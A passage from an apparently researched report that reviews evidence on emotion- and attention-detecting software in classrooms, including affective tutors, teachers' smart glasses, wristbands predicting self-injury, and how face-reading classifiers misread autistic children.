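| Affective AutoTutor | 84 | Boredom, confusion and frustration, from dialogue, body movement and face | Better learning in the second half-hour for learners who knew little; worse in the first half-hour for those who knew a lot |
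| GazeTutor | 48 | Inattention, from gaze | Better answers to deep-reasoning questions; somewhat lower gains for learners with low scholastic aptitude |
| ITSpoke | 72 | Uncertainty, from voice and wording | No significant gain |
| Learning companion | 61 children aged 11 to 13 | Face, posture, skin conductivity and pressure on the mouse | No significant effect on perseverance, frustration or motivation |

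Picard was one of the companion's two developers. An exploratory analysis suggested that the companion reduced frustration in girls, but each group had only seven or eight children.

AutoTutor helped weaker learners, and GazeTutor mainly helped stronger ones. The reviewers found that effectiveness almost always depended on the material or on differences between learners, such as gender, prior knowledge and scholastic aptitude. They give no results for disabled or neurodivergent learners, so a school can't assume that an average gain would extend to these learners.

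The tutoring system GazeTutor treated five seconds without a valid gaze reading as inattention and responded with remarks such as "Please pay attention". Hutt and colleagues point out that this rule would misjudge a student who closed her eyes to concentrate on the tutor's spoken explanation, or one whose eyes the tracker had lost.

Any extra help might improve learning, so a good test has to separate the effect of the help from the effect of the detection. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, did this with a program that tracked people's eyes while they read a long text about soap bubbles. When a reader's mind seemed to wander, the program asked her to explain the passage in her own words and, if the explanation was poor, to reread parts of it. Each reader had a partner in the control group who received the same interruptions at the same points, regardless of whether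 the partner was paying attention. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the detector timing the interruptions to the reader's own attention.

Straight after reading, the groups scored equally well. A week later, the first group did better on factual questions (d = 0.35) and inference questions (d = 0.31), where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.35 means the average reader in the first group would outscore about 64% of the control group. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, using multiple-choice questions, found no overall difference.

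Hutt and colleagues then tested the idea in ordinary biology lessons, with 287 high-school students across two studies. An eye tracker costing about $100 sat below each screen. The software summarised the last 30 seconds of eye movements in 57 features and estimated the probability that the student's mind was wandering. It responded by using the student's name, repeating material or asking a question. Compared with two control conditions, retention improved for students who started with little knowledge and whose minds wandered occasionally but not excessively. The mind of a pupil with ADHD may well wander too often for them to benefit.

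The detector in that study had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Missed cases and wrong flags both lower the score. A moderately accurate detector can therefore help some students if its responses are mild.

Knowing a learner's state is also not enough to choose a response. A pupil may be bored because she sees no point in the work or finds it too hard or too easy. D'Mello and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling less competent students how useful mathematics would be to them made them value it less, because they found the message threatening. *Towards an Understanding of Affect*, which applied detectors to a large set of tutoring data, found boredom more often on material students knew poorly, and frustration on both very hard and very easy material. Confusion can be useful. In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, characters in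 an educational game contradicted each other about the design of a study. The contradictions improved learning only among the learners they confused, so a teacher who rushed to remove every sign of confusion might do harm.

Some help needs no detector. In another experiment in the review, 93 people studied the US Constitution for 45 minutes. The researchers told some of them to imagine they were applying for a job as a copy-editor, and this group reported less confusion and frustration than a control group and learned more. Other systems used learners' own reports of how they felt to determine when to offer empathy. Few experiments compare detectors with asking learners directly, although asking would let learners control what they disclose.

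### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Language models have made it much easier to build a tutor that responds to emotion, but recent trials provide little evidence about the effect of such tutors on learning. Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, gave 30 people aged 15 to 55 a mathematics tutor that detected emotion from their messages and faces. Each person used the tutor with and without emotion detection, and satisfaction was generally higher with it. Participants also took mathematics tests, but the results section reports satisfaction and facial expressions, not test scores.

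Afterwards the participants corrected MathBuddy's labels for their emotions, 60% of which had been right. The system caught 98% of the moments that participants called negative, but 43% of its negative labels were wrong, and it missed 85% of the moments they called neutral. Its developers had chosen to rank any sign of emotion above neutrality. They had also tested the face-reading part on pictures that included neurodivergent people, but they reported only one accuracy figure, 76%, for the whole set.

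*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) used simulated students with videos of real faces, and people and AI models judged how empathetic the tutor's replies were. *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (2026) followed adults on online courses who practised presentations for 30 days. It compared their scores before and after, so it can't separate the effect of emotional feedback from the effect of a month's practice.

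A proper classroom trial of emotion detection is feasible. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) randomly assigned pupils in British mathematics lessons to written hints or a chat with a tutor. It then randomly assigned the chat group to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model under human supervision. MathBuddy's best version also uses LearnLM. The same design, with emotion detection turned on for half the pupils, would test whether detection helps them, which the recent studies leave open.

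### The teacher with smart glasses

A detector's output can also go to the teacher instead of the software. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that display a symbol above each pupil's head. The symbols are based on logs of the pupil's work in a mathematics program and mark behaviour such as two minutes without activity, rapid clicking through hints, or repeated errors without progress. Lumilo is therefore good evidence about log-based flags but provides little evidence about reading emotions.

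The experiment involved 343 middle-school pupils in 18 classes with eight teachers. Fifty-seven pupils missed at least one day, which left 286. The researchers randomly assigned each class to a teacher with the full glasses, a teacher whose glasses could only show pupils' screens from a distance, or a teacher without glasses. The pupils worked on linear equations for two lessons and took one test before the lessons and another after.

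Classes whose teachers had the full version of the glasses learned the most. These teachers spent much more time with pupils who had scored low on the first test, and those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other classes. High scorers did neither better nor worse. The article plots these gains but gives no effect sizes.

More than half of the gain also appeared in classes where the glasses showed no analytics, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. Pupils worked harder and avoided work less when they saw the teacher wearing the glasses. The researchers, quoted in Tes, said the effect may come from "students' awareness that a teacher is monitoring their activities". Critics of classroom surveillance could cite the same finding as evidence that pupils changed their behaviour when they felt watched. Holstein expects the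 effect to fade as the novelty wears off, and warns schools not to use the study to justify more monitoring.

The analytics still helped in other ways. One teacher said, "I wouldn't have known this student was doing this at this time." Another received an alert that a seventh-grader might be off task, thought this was out of character and asked how the pupil was feeling. The pupil had just been through a break-up, so the teacher offered a day off from mathematics. The alert correctly detected inactivity, and the teacher learned the reason because she knew the pupil well enough to think of asking.

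A successor, Lumilo 2, has nearly $2 million in federal funding until June 2027. *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2024) describes a planned study of about 60 classrooms that will measure pupils' sense of belonging as well as their learning. Teachers in the control groups will use a more limited version of the tool, so seeing a teacher in smart glasses shouldn't by itself explain any difference between the groups.

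### How well do teachers read faces?

Defenders of detectors say the technology should be compared with human teachers, not perfection. Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues have shown that trainee teachers can badly misread children.

In their first study, *Preservice teachers’ racialized emotion recognition, anger bias, and hostility attributions*, 40 prospective teachers labelled the emotions in 20 Black and White faces and judged videos of four boys misbehaving at school. On a scale from 1 (not hostile) to 5 (very hostile), they rated the Black boys' behaviour 3.37 on average and the White boys' 2.12. Halberstadt called the study preliminary and, NC State reported, said she didn't yet know whether the results applied to other people. Because the videos showed only four boys, differences between the videos could also explain some of the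 gap.

NC State's *Future teachers more likely to view Black children as angry* (2020) describes the second, larger study, in which 178 prospective teachers viewed 72 expressions of six emotions, divided equally by race and gender. They wrongly saw anger more often in Black boys and girls than in White ones. Education Week (2020) puts the difference at 1.36 times and adds that the faces belonged to child actors aged 9 to 13. The study included too few prospective teachers of colour to analyse each racial or ethnic group separately.

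The actors were posing, and the participants didn't know them or see what had happened before. A teacher who has known a child for a year may do better, or may have formed a fixed and unfair view of him. But the studies undermine the assumption that a school without detectors is free of biased emotion recognition.

Human bias is a reason to use a detector only if the detector didn't learn from similarly biased judgements. Suppose people with the bias that Halberstadt found label 1,000 calm moments of White children and 1,000 of Black children. They wrongly mark 100 of the first group as angry and 136 of the second. A detector that learned to reproduce their labels exactly would make the same 236 mistakes, but a test against those labels would show no false alarms for either group. A fairer teacher who correctly saw all 2,000 moments as calm would be marked wrong 236 times, so the detector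 would score better than she did.

Detectors can avoid this problem if their labels don't depend on observers' judgments. Hutt and colleagues trained theirs on 135 high-school students' own reports of mind wandering, and Lumilo's two-minute rule doesn't require anyone to interpret a face. MathBuddy's text detector learned from a language model's labels, which are not clearly independent of human judgment because language models learn from what people write.

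Even an unbiased detector leaves the teacher's bias in place if she decides how to respond to its alerts. One teacher using Lumilo said, "I would also use their body language to judge the situation." A correct alert gives a teacher who tends to see anger in Black children another occasion to see it. A school therefore needs to compare teachers who have the detector with teachers who don't, because testing the detector against the teacher doesn't show what happens when the teacher uses it.

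### Sensing distress that others miss

Some people can't easily tell others how they feel, and their faces may not show it. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* explains that carers of autistic young people who speak little or show little outward emotion often have to guess whether the young person is in pain or distress. *Beyond the Outburst*, a review of irritability in autistic adults, adds that a person's bodily arousal may not match their outward expression, so observers can miss serious distress. Because neither watching nor asking works well in these cases, the case for a sensor is much stronger than for a pupil who can say that she is bored.

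Matthew Goodwin of Northeastern University has spent years testing whether a wristband can give carers some warning of aggression. The largest study, *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023), enrolled 86 autistic patients in four psychiatric hospitals. Eight couldn't wear the band, often because they were sensitive to touch, and the hospitals discharged eight others before anyone could observe them. The remaining 70 were aged 5 to 19. Nearly half spoke little or not at all, 89% were male and 90% were White. The band was a commercial product of Empatica, which Picard co-founded.

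The band recorded pulse, the skin's electrical conductivity and movement while staff noted the start and end of every episode of aggression, 6,665 in 497 hours. The word "aggression" is misleading, because 60% of these episodes were self-injury, 31% were tantrums or meltdowns, and only 9% were aggression towards other people.

Every 15 seconds, a model used the previous one to three minutes of data to estimate whether an episode would begin soon. Its AUC was 0.80 for predicting episodes in the next three minutes, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.77 for patients who were not in the training data.

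These figures depend partly on staff records, because the best models also used the time since the last recorded episode. Self-injury often came in bursts of very short episodes, and one patient accounted for about a third of it. A model can do quite well by predicting that a burst will continue. When the team removed moments that fell within an episode and measured time from the end of the last one, the AUC for new patients fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The lower figure is still well above chance, and it is a better guide to how much warning a carer might get of something new.

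The team analysed the data after recording ended in March 2020, so nobody on the wards received a warning and the study can't show whether one would have prevented an episode. The researchers also didn't choose a threshold for triggering a warning, which they said would require work with clinicians and carers. Without a threshold, there is no false alarm rate for an alert that a school might buy.

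### From a hospital ward to a classroom

The wards were somewhat like schools in that the patients' days included lessons. But each patient had a confirmed diagnosis and a known history of aggression or self-injury, and staff prepared patients for the band by gradually increasing the time they wore it. Trained observers recorded behaviour that others could check, and they agreed closely, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.95. Boredom has no such visible event to test a prediction against, so success at predicting self-injury doesn't show that a wristband can detect boredom.

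Episodes were also much more frequent than they would be in most classrooms, averaging 13 an hour across all the observations. If a pupil had one episode in a 25-hour school week, a system that makes a prediction every 15 seconds would make 6,000 predictions that week, 12 of them in the three minutes before the episode. If it caught all 12 and had a false alarm rate of 10%, it would also raise about 599 false alarms, so only 2% of its alerts would be right. Many of the false alarms would come in runs, causing fewer than 599 separate interruptions, but a teacher would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Imbiriba and colleagues call for larger trials outside hospitals, with more varied participants.

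For a few pupils, the benefit may justify a good deal of inconvenience. A pupil who regularly injures herself, and whose parents and teachers can't see it coming, may gain much more from a one-minute warning than she loses through unnecessary offers of a break. This is a good reason to choose a tool for her and test it on her, but it doesn't justify giving wristbands to the whole class.

### Can a school keep to the conditions?

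The researchers' first condition for this work is consent. In the hospital study, guardians gave it, as the law requires for children. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* also stresses nonverbal signs of assent, so that a young person who can't say no can still refuse, for example by repeatedly pulling off the band. A school can respect a refusal if it introduces a device for one pupil at a time, but not easily if a camera films the whole room, because it would have to switch the camera off for everyone. A pupil who refuses also needs an equally good lesson without the sensor, so that she isn't pressured into accepting it.

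Hutt and colleagues add that a response should be "fail-soft", meaning it does no harm if the detector is wrong. For example, a question about osmosis does little harm to a student who was already paying attention. They designed their response after interviewing 25 students and holding a half-day discussion with three teachers. Schools can meet this condition fairly easily by choosing software that offers help instead of reprimands, although even a harmless question becomes a burden for a pupil whom the system misreads all day.

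Holstein's condition is that the tool shouldn't make pupils feel policed. This is harder to guarantee, because one teacher may respond to a "Zzz" by going over to help, while another may keep the pupil in at break. A school could ban disciplinary use, but a teacher can't make herself forget an alert when she later decides whom to believe about a fight. The ban would be more credible if the software deleted its alerts at the end of the lesson and never put them in a pupil's file.

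Learner control has the least evidence behind it. Picard's group built a device that let an autistic person monitor her own facial reactions. A wristband could similarly vibrate when a pupil's arousal rises, alerting only her, so that she can decide whether to leave the room. This would answer much of the objection about power, and the school would need to do little more than let her step outside. The European ban's medical exception might cover some devices of this kind, but a school could adopt the safeguards whatever the law requires.

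The hospital patients are a harder case because many of them couldn't act on a private signal, so somebody else would have to receive it. If a school learns that a child may be about to hurt herself or a classmate, it also can't leave the decision entirely to her. The people who most need the sensor are therefore often the least able to control it. The pupil, as far as she is able, could agree beforehand with her family and teachers on who receives an alert and what that person may do. They might allow a teacher to lower the noise or offer a break, but not to restrain her or send her home because a wristband predicted trouble.

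## Do faces, gaze and movement show what autistic learners feel?

The case for wristbands starts from the claim that an autistic person's face may not show their distress. If that is true, a classroom camera will misread some autistic pupils, and so will the people who label its training data. The evidence is stronger for some signs than for others, and autistic people vary widely.

Clinicians also diagnose autism partly by unusual facial expression. Diagnosed people as a group will therefore differ from others in facial expression partly because clinicians selected for it, and studies may miss autistic people whose faces are easy to read.

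### Smaller, larger and differently shaped expressions

A meta-analysis of 37 papers found that autistic people made facial expressions less often than comparison groups, and that their expressions looked more awkward and suited the situation less well. Jacques, Courchesne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* that the studies were small, with 4 to 54 autistic participants each, and that the results for young children varied widely.

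In *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) showed three short funny videos to 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic people, aged 6 to 63, while software measured how far they raised their cheeks and the corners of their mouths. On average, the autistic participants raised the corners of their mouths slightly less. But a statistical procedure divided them by how much they smiled into a group of 89 who smiled less than the non-autistic participants and a group of 35 who smiled more. The 35 were younger on average, and their carers described them as more impulsive.

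These two groups may be less distinct than they sound. Dividing people by how much they smile tends to put one group above the general average and the other below it, and the researchers did not divide the non-autistic participants in the same way. The wide spread in smiling matters more for a detector than the exact division, because a single threshold would miss amusement in many autistic viewers and overestimate it in others. Bangerter and colleagues did not measure what anyone felt, and they warn that a person who smiles less may be just as happy.

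Autistic and non-autistic people can also move their faces differently to express the same emotion. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They transferred the movements to a standard computer-generated face so that differences in facial features would not distort the comparison. To show anger, the autistic adults used their mouths more and their eyebrows less than the non-autistic adults did. Their smiles were smaller and involved the eyes less, and for sadness they tended to raise the upper lip more.

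A detector that relies on lowered brows would be more likely to miss anger in these autistic adults. It might also miss confusion, since the proposed expression for confusion includes lowered brows too. But the experiment did not include confusion, and adults' posed expressions may differ from those children make in a lesson.

### What raters see when they can answer "unknown"

Jacques and colleagues filmed 37 autistic and 39 non-autistic children, aged two to four, for about half an hour each in a playroom. The room contained objects likely to interest autistic children, such as magnetic letters and numbers, and nobody tried to stop repetitive behaviour. Two raters, who didn't know which children were autistic, coded each facial expression as positive, negative or neutral. If they could see that a child was expressing something but couldn't tell what, they coded it as "unknown", an option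 most detectors lack.

The raters used "unknown" for 16 of the 37 autistic children and for none of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in positive, negative or neutral expressions. Unknown expressions averaged 14 seconds per autistic child, which was only about 1% of the time the raters could code but more than twice the 6.5 seconds of negative expression. A detector that must always choose a familiar category would assign one to those 14 seconds too, and could easily report more distress than the raters saw.

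The study suggests that autistic children may appear less cheerful in other studies partly because researchers give them dull things to do, but it doesn't show that they smile as much as other children. They smiled for 98 seconds on average, against 142 for the other children. The gap was widest in the part of the session most like a lesson, when an adult presented the objects one at a time and the averages were 59 and 104 seconds. That difference did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for making several comparisons, but a larger study might confirm it.

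The raters judged facial expressions rather than feelings. Their instructions counted frowning as negative, for example, although a child may frown while concentrating. The study shows that when raters could say they didn't understand an expression, they did so only for autistic children, though this may not hold for other ages or raters.

### Repetitive movement

The same recordings provide some evidence about stimming. The researchers checked the autistic children's facial expressions while the children flapped their hands, moved their arms repetitively or looked at objects from very close up. No child showed a negative expression during any of these. Depending on the type of stimming, 16% to 24% of the children showed a positive expression at some point during it, and 24% to 51% showed a neutral one.

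A detector that treats every repetitive movement as agitation would therefore have been wrong about these children. But they showed few negative expressions, so there was little chance of seeing one alongside a repetitive movement, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. It also depends on the children's faces showing distress when they felt it. A pupil may well rock because a noisy classroom is upsetting her, but she may also rock because she is enjoying a problem or to help herself concentrate. A camera can't distinguish between these reasons from the movement alone.

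### Looking away

Many people look away from a face while they work out an answer, because watching a face takes effort. *Deep learning based approach for Behavior classification* mentions that eye contact distresses some autistic people, so an autistic pupil may have another reason to look away. A system that equates attention with looking at the teacher would record these pupils as inattentive while they are thinking hard.

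Eye contact can mean different things in different pairs. According to the review *Communication in Autistic Adults*, two non-autistic people get on better when they look at each other more and give more small signals that they are listening. In autistic pairs, less of both predicted better rapport. This evidence comes from conversations between adults, and rapport isn't the same as attention, but it contradicts the assumption that more eye contact always means more engagement. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which hiring software might treat a candidate's lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence.

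Looking away is a bigger problem for software that converts gaze into attention than for software that only classifies expressions. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five current expression models on photographs of 52 children from the general population and found them 6 percentage points less accurate when the child's eyes were turned aside. An autistic pupil who looks out of the window may be thinking or may be bored. To tell the difference, a researcher could vary the difficulty of the questions and see whether the pupil looks away more often before the hard ones and then answers them correctly.

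### Masking

Masking produces the opposite error. An autistic girl may keep her hands still, watch the teacher and smile when her classmates do, because she has learned that people treat her better when she does. A classroom AI system would classify her as attentive and content even if she was overwhelmed, and her teacher would have no reason to check.

Much of what researchers know about masking comes from autistic people's own accounts, because a successfully masked expression looks genuine. Keating's experiment shows that a deliberate expression need not reflect feeling, since each participant posed happiness 32 times on request without having to feel happy. Autistic pupils may not all mask, however. Bangerter and colleagues cite research suggesting that some autistic people are less likely than others to adjust their expressions to what a situation seems to require, which might help explain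 the 35 who smiled so much. Masking may also depend on who is present, and being monitored could increase it.

### When a learner can't name the feeling

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common among autistic people, but many don't have it and some non-autistic people do. In Keating's study, the autistic adults averaged 62 on an alexithymia scale from 20 to 100, and the non-autistic adults averaged 43.

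Alexithymia may explain some differences that researchers have attributed to autism. Bangerter and colleagues describe a study in which 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children watched emotional videos. The two groups were about equally facially expressive, but the autistic children who also had alexithymia were less so. Keating and colleagues found that people with more alexithymia posed angry and happy faces that were more alike. They smiled more when posing anger and turned down the corners of their mouths more when posing happiness. Autism made no difference to this overlap once the analysis accounted for alexithymia. A school therefore couldn't tell from an autism diagnosis alone whose anger an emotion-recognition system is likely to misclassify as happiness.

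The same difficulty weakens the best check on a detector, which is to ask the learner. A pupil may know something is wrong but be unable to say whether she is frustrated, anxious or hungry. If she picks a word at random from a menu, the detector will learn from an unreliable label. Even the alexithymia scale asks people to judge how well they know their own feelings.

Adults' reports of what autistic learners feel aren't necessarily more accurate than the learners' own. Jacques and colleagues cite research in which parents reported more negative and fewer positive emotions in their autistic children than in other children, while the young people's own reports showed neither difference. The parents may have noticed distress that their children couldn't name, or mistaken other expressions for distress. In everyday teaching, a practical question such as "Would you like a break?" avoids this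 problem because a pupil can answer it without naming an emotion.

### Four commercial products in 2020

In *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2020) at Stanford University reported what they believed was the first test of commercial emotion classifiers on children with developmental delays. They recruited 21 autistic children, 18 of them boys, with an average age of seven. Each child played a game like charades with a parent, who held a phone to their own forehead. The phone showed the child an emotion to act out and filmed the child while the parent guessed.

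Two people labelled the frames. The team discarded more than 2,000 frames for poor quality and another 718 because the two labellers disagreed. It then tested products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Sighthound, on 2,602 frames.

| Raters' label | Frames | Correct, worst product | Correct, best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 679 (49%) | 902 (65%) |
| Happy | 864 | 545 (63%) | 709 (82%) |
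| Surprised | 165 | 80 (48%) | 94 (57%) |
| Disgusted | 69 | 0 | 10 (14%) |
| Sad | 60 | 10 (17%) | 20 (33%) |
| Angry | 51 | 3 (6%) | 6 (12%) |

Google's product had no category for neutral or disgusted faces, so those two rows compare only the other three products. Sighthound had the best overall accuracy, 60.18%, but a program that labelled every face neutral would have scored 53.5%. The products also disagreed. One neutral face was labelled "confused" by the first, "disgusted" by the second and "happy" by the third, while the fourth gave no result.

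The team scored three of the products strictly, counting an answer as wrong if no emotion had a probability above 70%. Some of the failures were therefore low-confidence results, which would do less harm in a classroom than confident mistakes. But leaving out the 718 disputed frames probably made the test easier, because it removed faces that people had found hard to read.

The study's main weakness is that it had no non-autistic children, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from autism and how much from age. Hallmen and colleagues' results suggest that age, or the difference between studio portraits and more natural pictures, could account for a lot of the error. Their five models were between 49% and 64% accurate on photographs of children aged two to eight from the general population. Four of the five had scored between 89% and 96% on posed studio portraits of children. The mix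 of emotions differed from Kalantarian's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but software can evidently read emotions poorly in young children who aren't autistic.

The products have changed. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion estimates in its face-analysis service, and a school can't use a test published in April 2020 to judge how the other companies' current versions perform.

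### A comparison with non-autistic children

Grossard, Dapogny and colleagues (2020), in *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions*, included a comparison group, which Kalantarian's study lacked. They filmed 36 autistic and 157 non-autistic French children, aged 6 to 12, making joyful, angry, sad or neutral faces, either on request or by copying an animated character. They trained a classifier on the non-autistic children and tested it on children from both groups who were not in its training data.

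The classifier correctly identified about 82% of the non-autistic children's expressions and 69% of the autistic children's. The gap was small for happiness (90% against 85%) and large for anger (80% against 59%). The classifier mistook anger for happiness in 19% of the autistic children's angry images, compared with 5% of the non-autistic children's. A teacher relying on such a system might leave an angry child alone because it labelled her happy. But there were only 58 angry images of autistic children, so the difference in how often anger was mistaken for happiness comes to about eight images.

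The gap remained when the researchers compared the autistic children with non-autistic children of similar age, sex and city, so age is unlikely to explain it. Lighting or nerves could have played a part, because the team filmed the non-autistic children at school and the autistic children a year later in hospitals. But the setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a classifier trained and tested only on the hospital recordings did no better, at 66%.

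Human judges also rated the autistic children's expressions as less recognisable and convincing. Unlike the raters in Montreal, these judges belonged to the research team and knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced their ratings. The difference was modest. The team's statistical model put non-autistic children's advantage over autistic children at a factor of 1.44, only slightly more than the advantage of children from Nice over children from Paris, which was about 1.37.

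The classifier used only expressions that the judges had rated above 7 out of 10, which excluded more than half of the images in each group. The 69% accuracy therefore applies to the clearest posed faces, and it would probably be lower for an autistic pupil's ordinary expressions in a lesson.

Happiness may be the exception. *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations* cites a study in which the commercial program Affectiva detected happy faces about equally well in autistic and non-autistic children. This is consistent with the small gap Grossard found for happiness. However, schools have more reason to look for frustration and distress.

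### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer software has not clearly solved the problem. Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, used recordings of autistic children singing, imitating movements and answering questions with a humanoid robot. Three students had labelled each second of video. FaceReader, a commercial program, matched the majority label 40% of the time. Because most of the labelled emotions were happiness, the researchers also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the program's accuracy on each of the six emotions. It was 18%, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

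When the team combined FaceReader with a wristband's readings of heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductivity, balanced accuracy rose to 64%. This is limited evidence for using several sensors, because the combined model, like the Soroti prototype, has no "none of these" option. The team also excluded from scoring every second in which the students had seen none of the six emotions or had all disagreed, and such seconds may be common in a lesson. The study also had no non-autistic comparison group.

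Another test can't show whether the software was right. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) used about 50,000 frames of 15 autistic children reacting as a robot called their names. It took the "true" emotions from two existing face-reading programs, so a high score would only mean that the new network agreed with those programs.

Hallmen and colleagues audited five current models on general datasets of children, not datasets specific to autistic children. On one set of spontaneous videos, the models were right 30% to 42% of the time, while a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. On another set, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If software reads spontaneous expressions this badly in children generally, a school can't assume that it works for autistic children,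 and equal error rates for the two groups wouldn't make it reliable.

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, might do better because they can take account of the surroundings. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tested four such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. On individual students in DAiSEE, the video collection used by the Soroti team, the models' agreement with the labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.10, where 0 means chance agreement. The best two reached about 0.60 on whole classroom scenes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well have improved. DAiSEE's labels come from strangers, so a low score may also partly reflect labelling mistakes.

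*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that general models without special training leaned towards positive emotions. That tendency would be a problem in a system for children whose anger a classifier already tends to label as joy, but the study didn't test autistic people.

Developers have used multimodal models with autistic children, but to look for signs of autism rather than to read their feelings. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, trained and tested theirs on 1,035 participants in China. Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, use short home videos. Their senior author, Dennis Wall, also led the Kalantarian study. A model could recognise autism very accurately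 and still be unable to tell whether a child is enjoying the lesson.

### Does misreading run both ways?

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they experience the world very differently. He calls this the double empathy problem, and *The social self* quotes his description of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". Milton objects to treating the confusion as a defect of the autistic person alone.

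The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 72 people, who passed information along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Chains of only autistic people kept the information about as well as chains of only non-autistic people. Mixed chains lost more, and people in them felt less rapport. The all-autistic chains should have done worst if autistic people simply communicated badly.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with more people at three sites, predicting in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* that mixed chains would again lose the most information. The results only partly supported this prediction. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) lists lower rapport in mixed pairs among the findings, but no greater loss of information. The University of Edinburgh's *Study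 sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) describes communication between autistic and non-autistic people as different but "just as successful". This is still evidence against a general autistic deficit in communication, but it weakens the claim that mixed pairs fail to understand each other.

The discomfort may not be mutual either. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025), 143 adults built towers in groups of four. Autistic participants felt less rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, while non-autistic participants felt about the same rapport whether or not their group included autistic people. A non-autistic teacher could likewise think a conversation had gone well when her autistic pupil did not.

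The evidence on faces supports half of Milton's argument. *Do you feel me?* reports that non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people, but autistic observers were equally poor at reading the autistic faces. Keating and colleagues suggest that the two groups' faces may be "speaking a different language", but if autistic people shared a language of expression, they should read one another better than this. Grossard and colleagues think that autistic expressions vary from person to person, and point out that training their classifier on autistic children didn't help it. Both could be partly right, since autistic expressions could differ from non-autistic ones on average and also vary widely among autistic people. Photographs also remove the voice, the situation and any knowledge of the person, which autistic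 friends may rely on to read each other.

The evidence therefore supports Milton's argument better as an account of how people get on than of how they read faces. Even so, the argument points to a disadvantage of detectors. In the larger experiment, people who knew whether their partner was autistic had better rapport, perhaps because they made allowances. A teacher can also make allowances once she knows a pupil, but a detector with a fixed reference norm will apply that norm to the pupil every day.

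### The missing classroom study

Grossard's experiment is good evidence that a model trained on non-autistic children can misclassify autistic children's posed anger, sadness and neutral faces more often. Jacques's study makes it likely that people will also find some spontaneous expressions unreadable. Neither study took place during a lesson or measured whether a child was bored, confused or paying attention.

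There is much less research on classrooms. *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research* (de Belen, Bednarz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 94 studies from 2009 to 2019. Of the 25 studies on facial expressions, 21 had no more than 20 autistic participants each. Only one of the 25 tried to predict engagement and learning, and it had seven participants, aged 8 to 19. It is therefore reasonable to infer from laboratory work that classroom cameras raise more false alarms for autistic pupils, but these studies don't show how large the difference would be in a school.

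To find out, researchers would need to film autistic and non-autistic pupils of the same age in the same ordinary lessons, using the same cameras. They should test a system that schools can buy, set to the threshold its maker recommends, and report its false alarm and miss rates for each group. They should also measure alexithymia, since it may predict errors better than a diagnosis does.

Such a study could be fairly small. Suppose the actual false alarm rates were 10% for non-autistic pupils and 30% for autistic pupils, as in the invented school. With one moment of work from each pupil, researchers would need about 62 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using several moments from each pupil would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because moments from the same pupil tend to be similar.

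It is hard to establish what each pupil was really doing or feeling. Researchers could briefly interrupt the pupil to ask her, accepting "I don't know" as an answer, and then test her on the last few minutes of the lesson. An adult who knows her well and trained observers who don't know her diagnosis could also watch the recording and give separate opinions. None of these sources is reliable alone, particularly for a pupil with alexithymia, but moments on which most of them agreed would provide a much better test than a stranger's label.

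If the system then made more errors about autistic pupils than about other pupils of the same age, age could no longer explain the gap. If it made as many errors about one group as the other, the school would have a reason to reject it for all its pupils. If the gap appeared when the system's results were compared with the pupils' own answers and test results, but not when they were compared with the observers' labels, the observers were probably making the same mistakes as the software.

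## Do stillness, gaze and speech show attention in learners with ADHD or a physical, sensory or speech disability?

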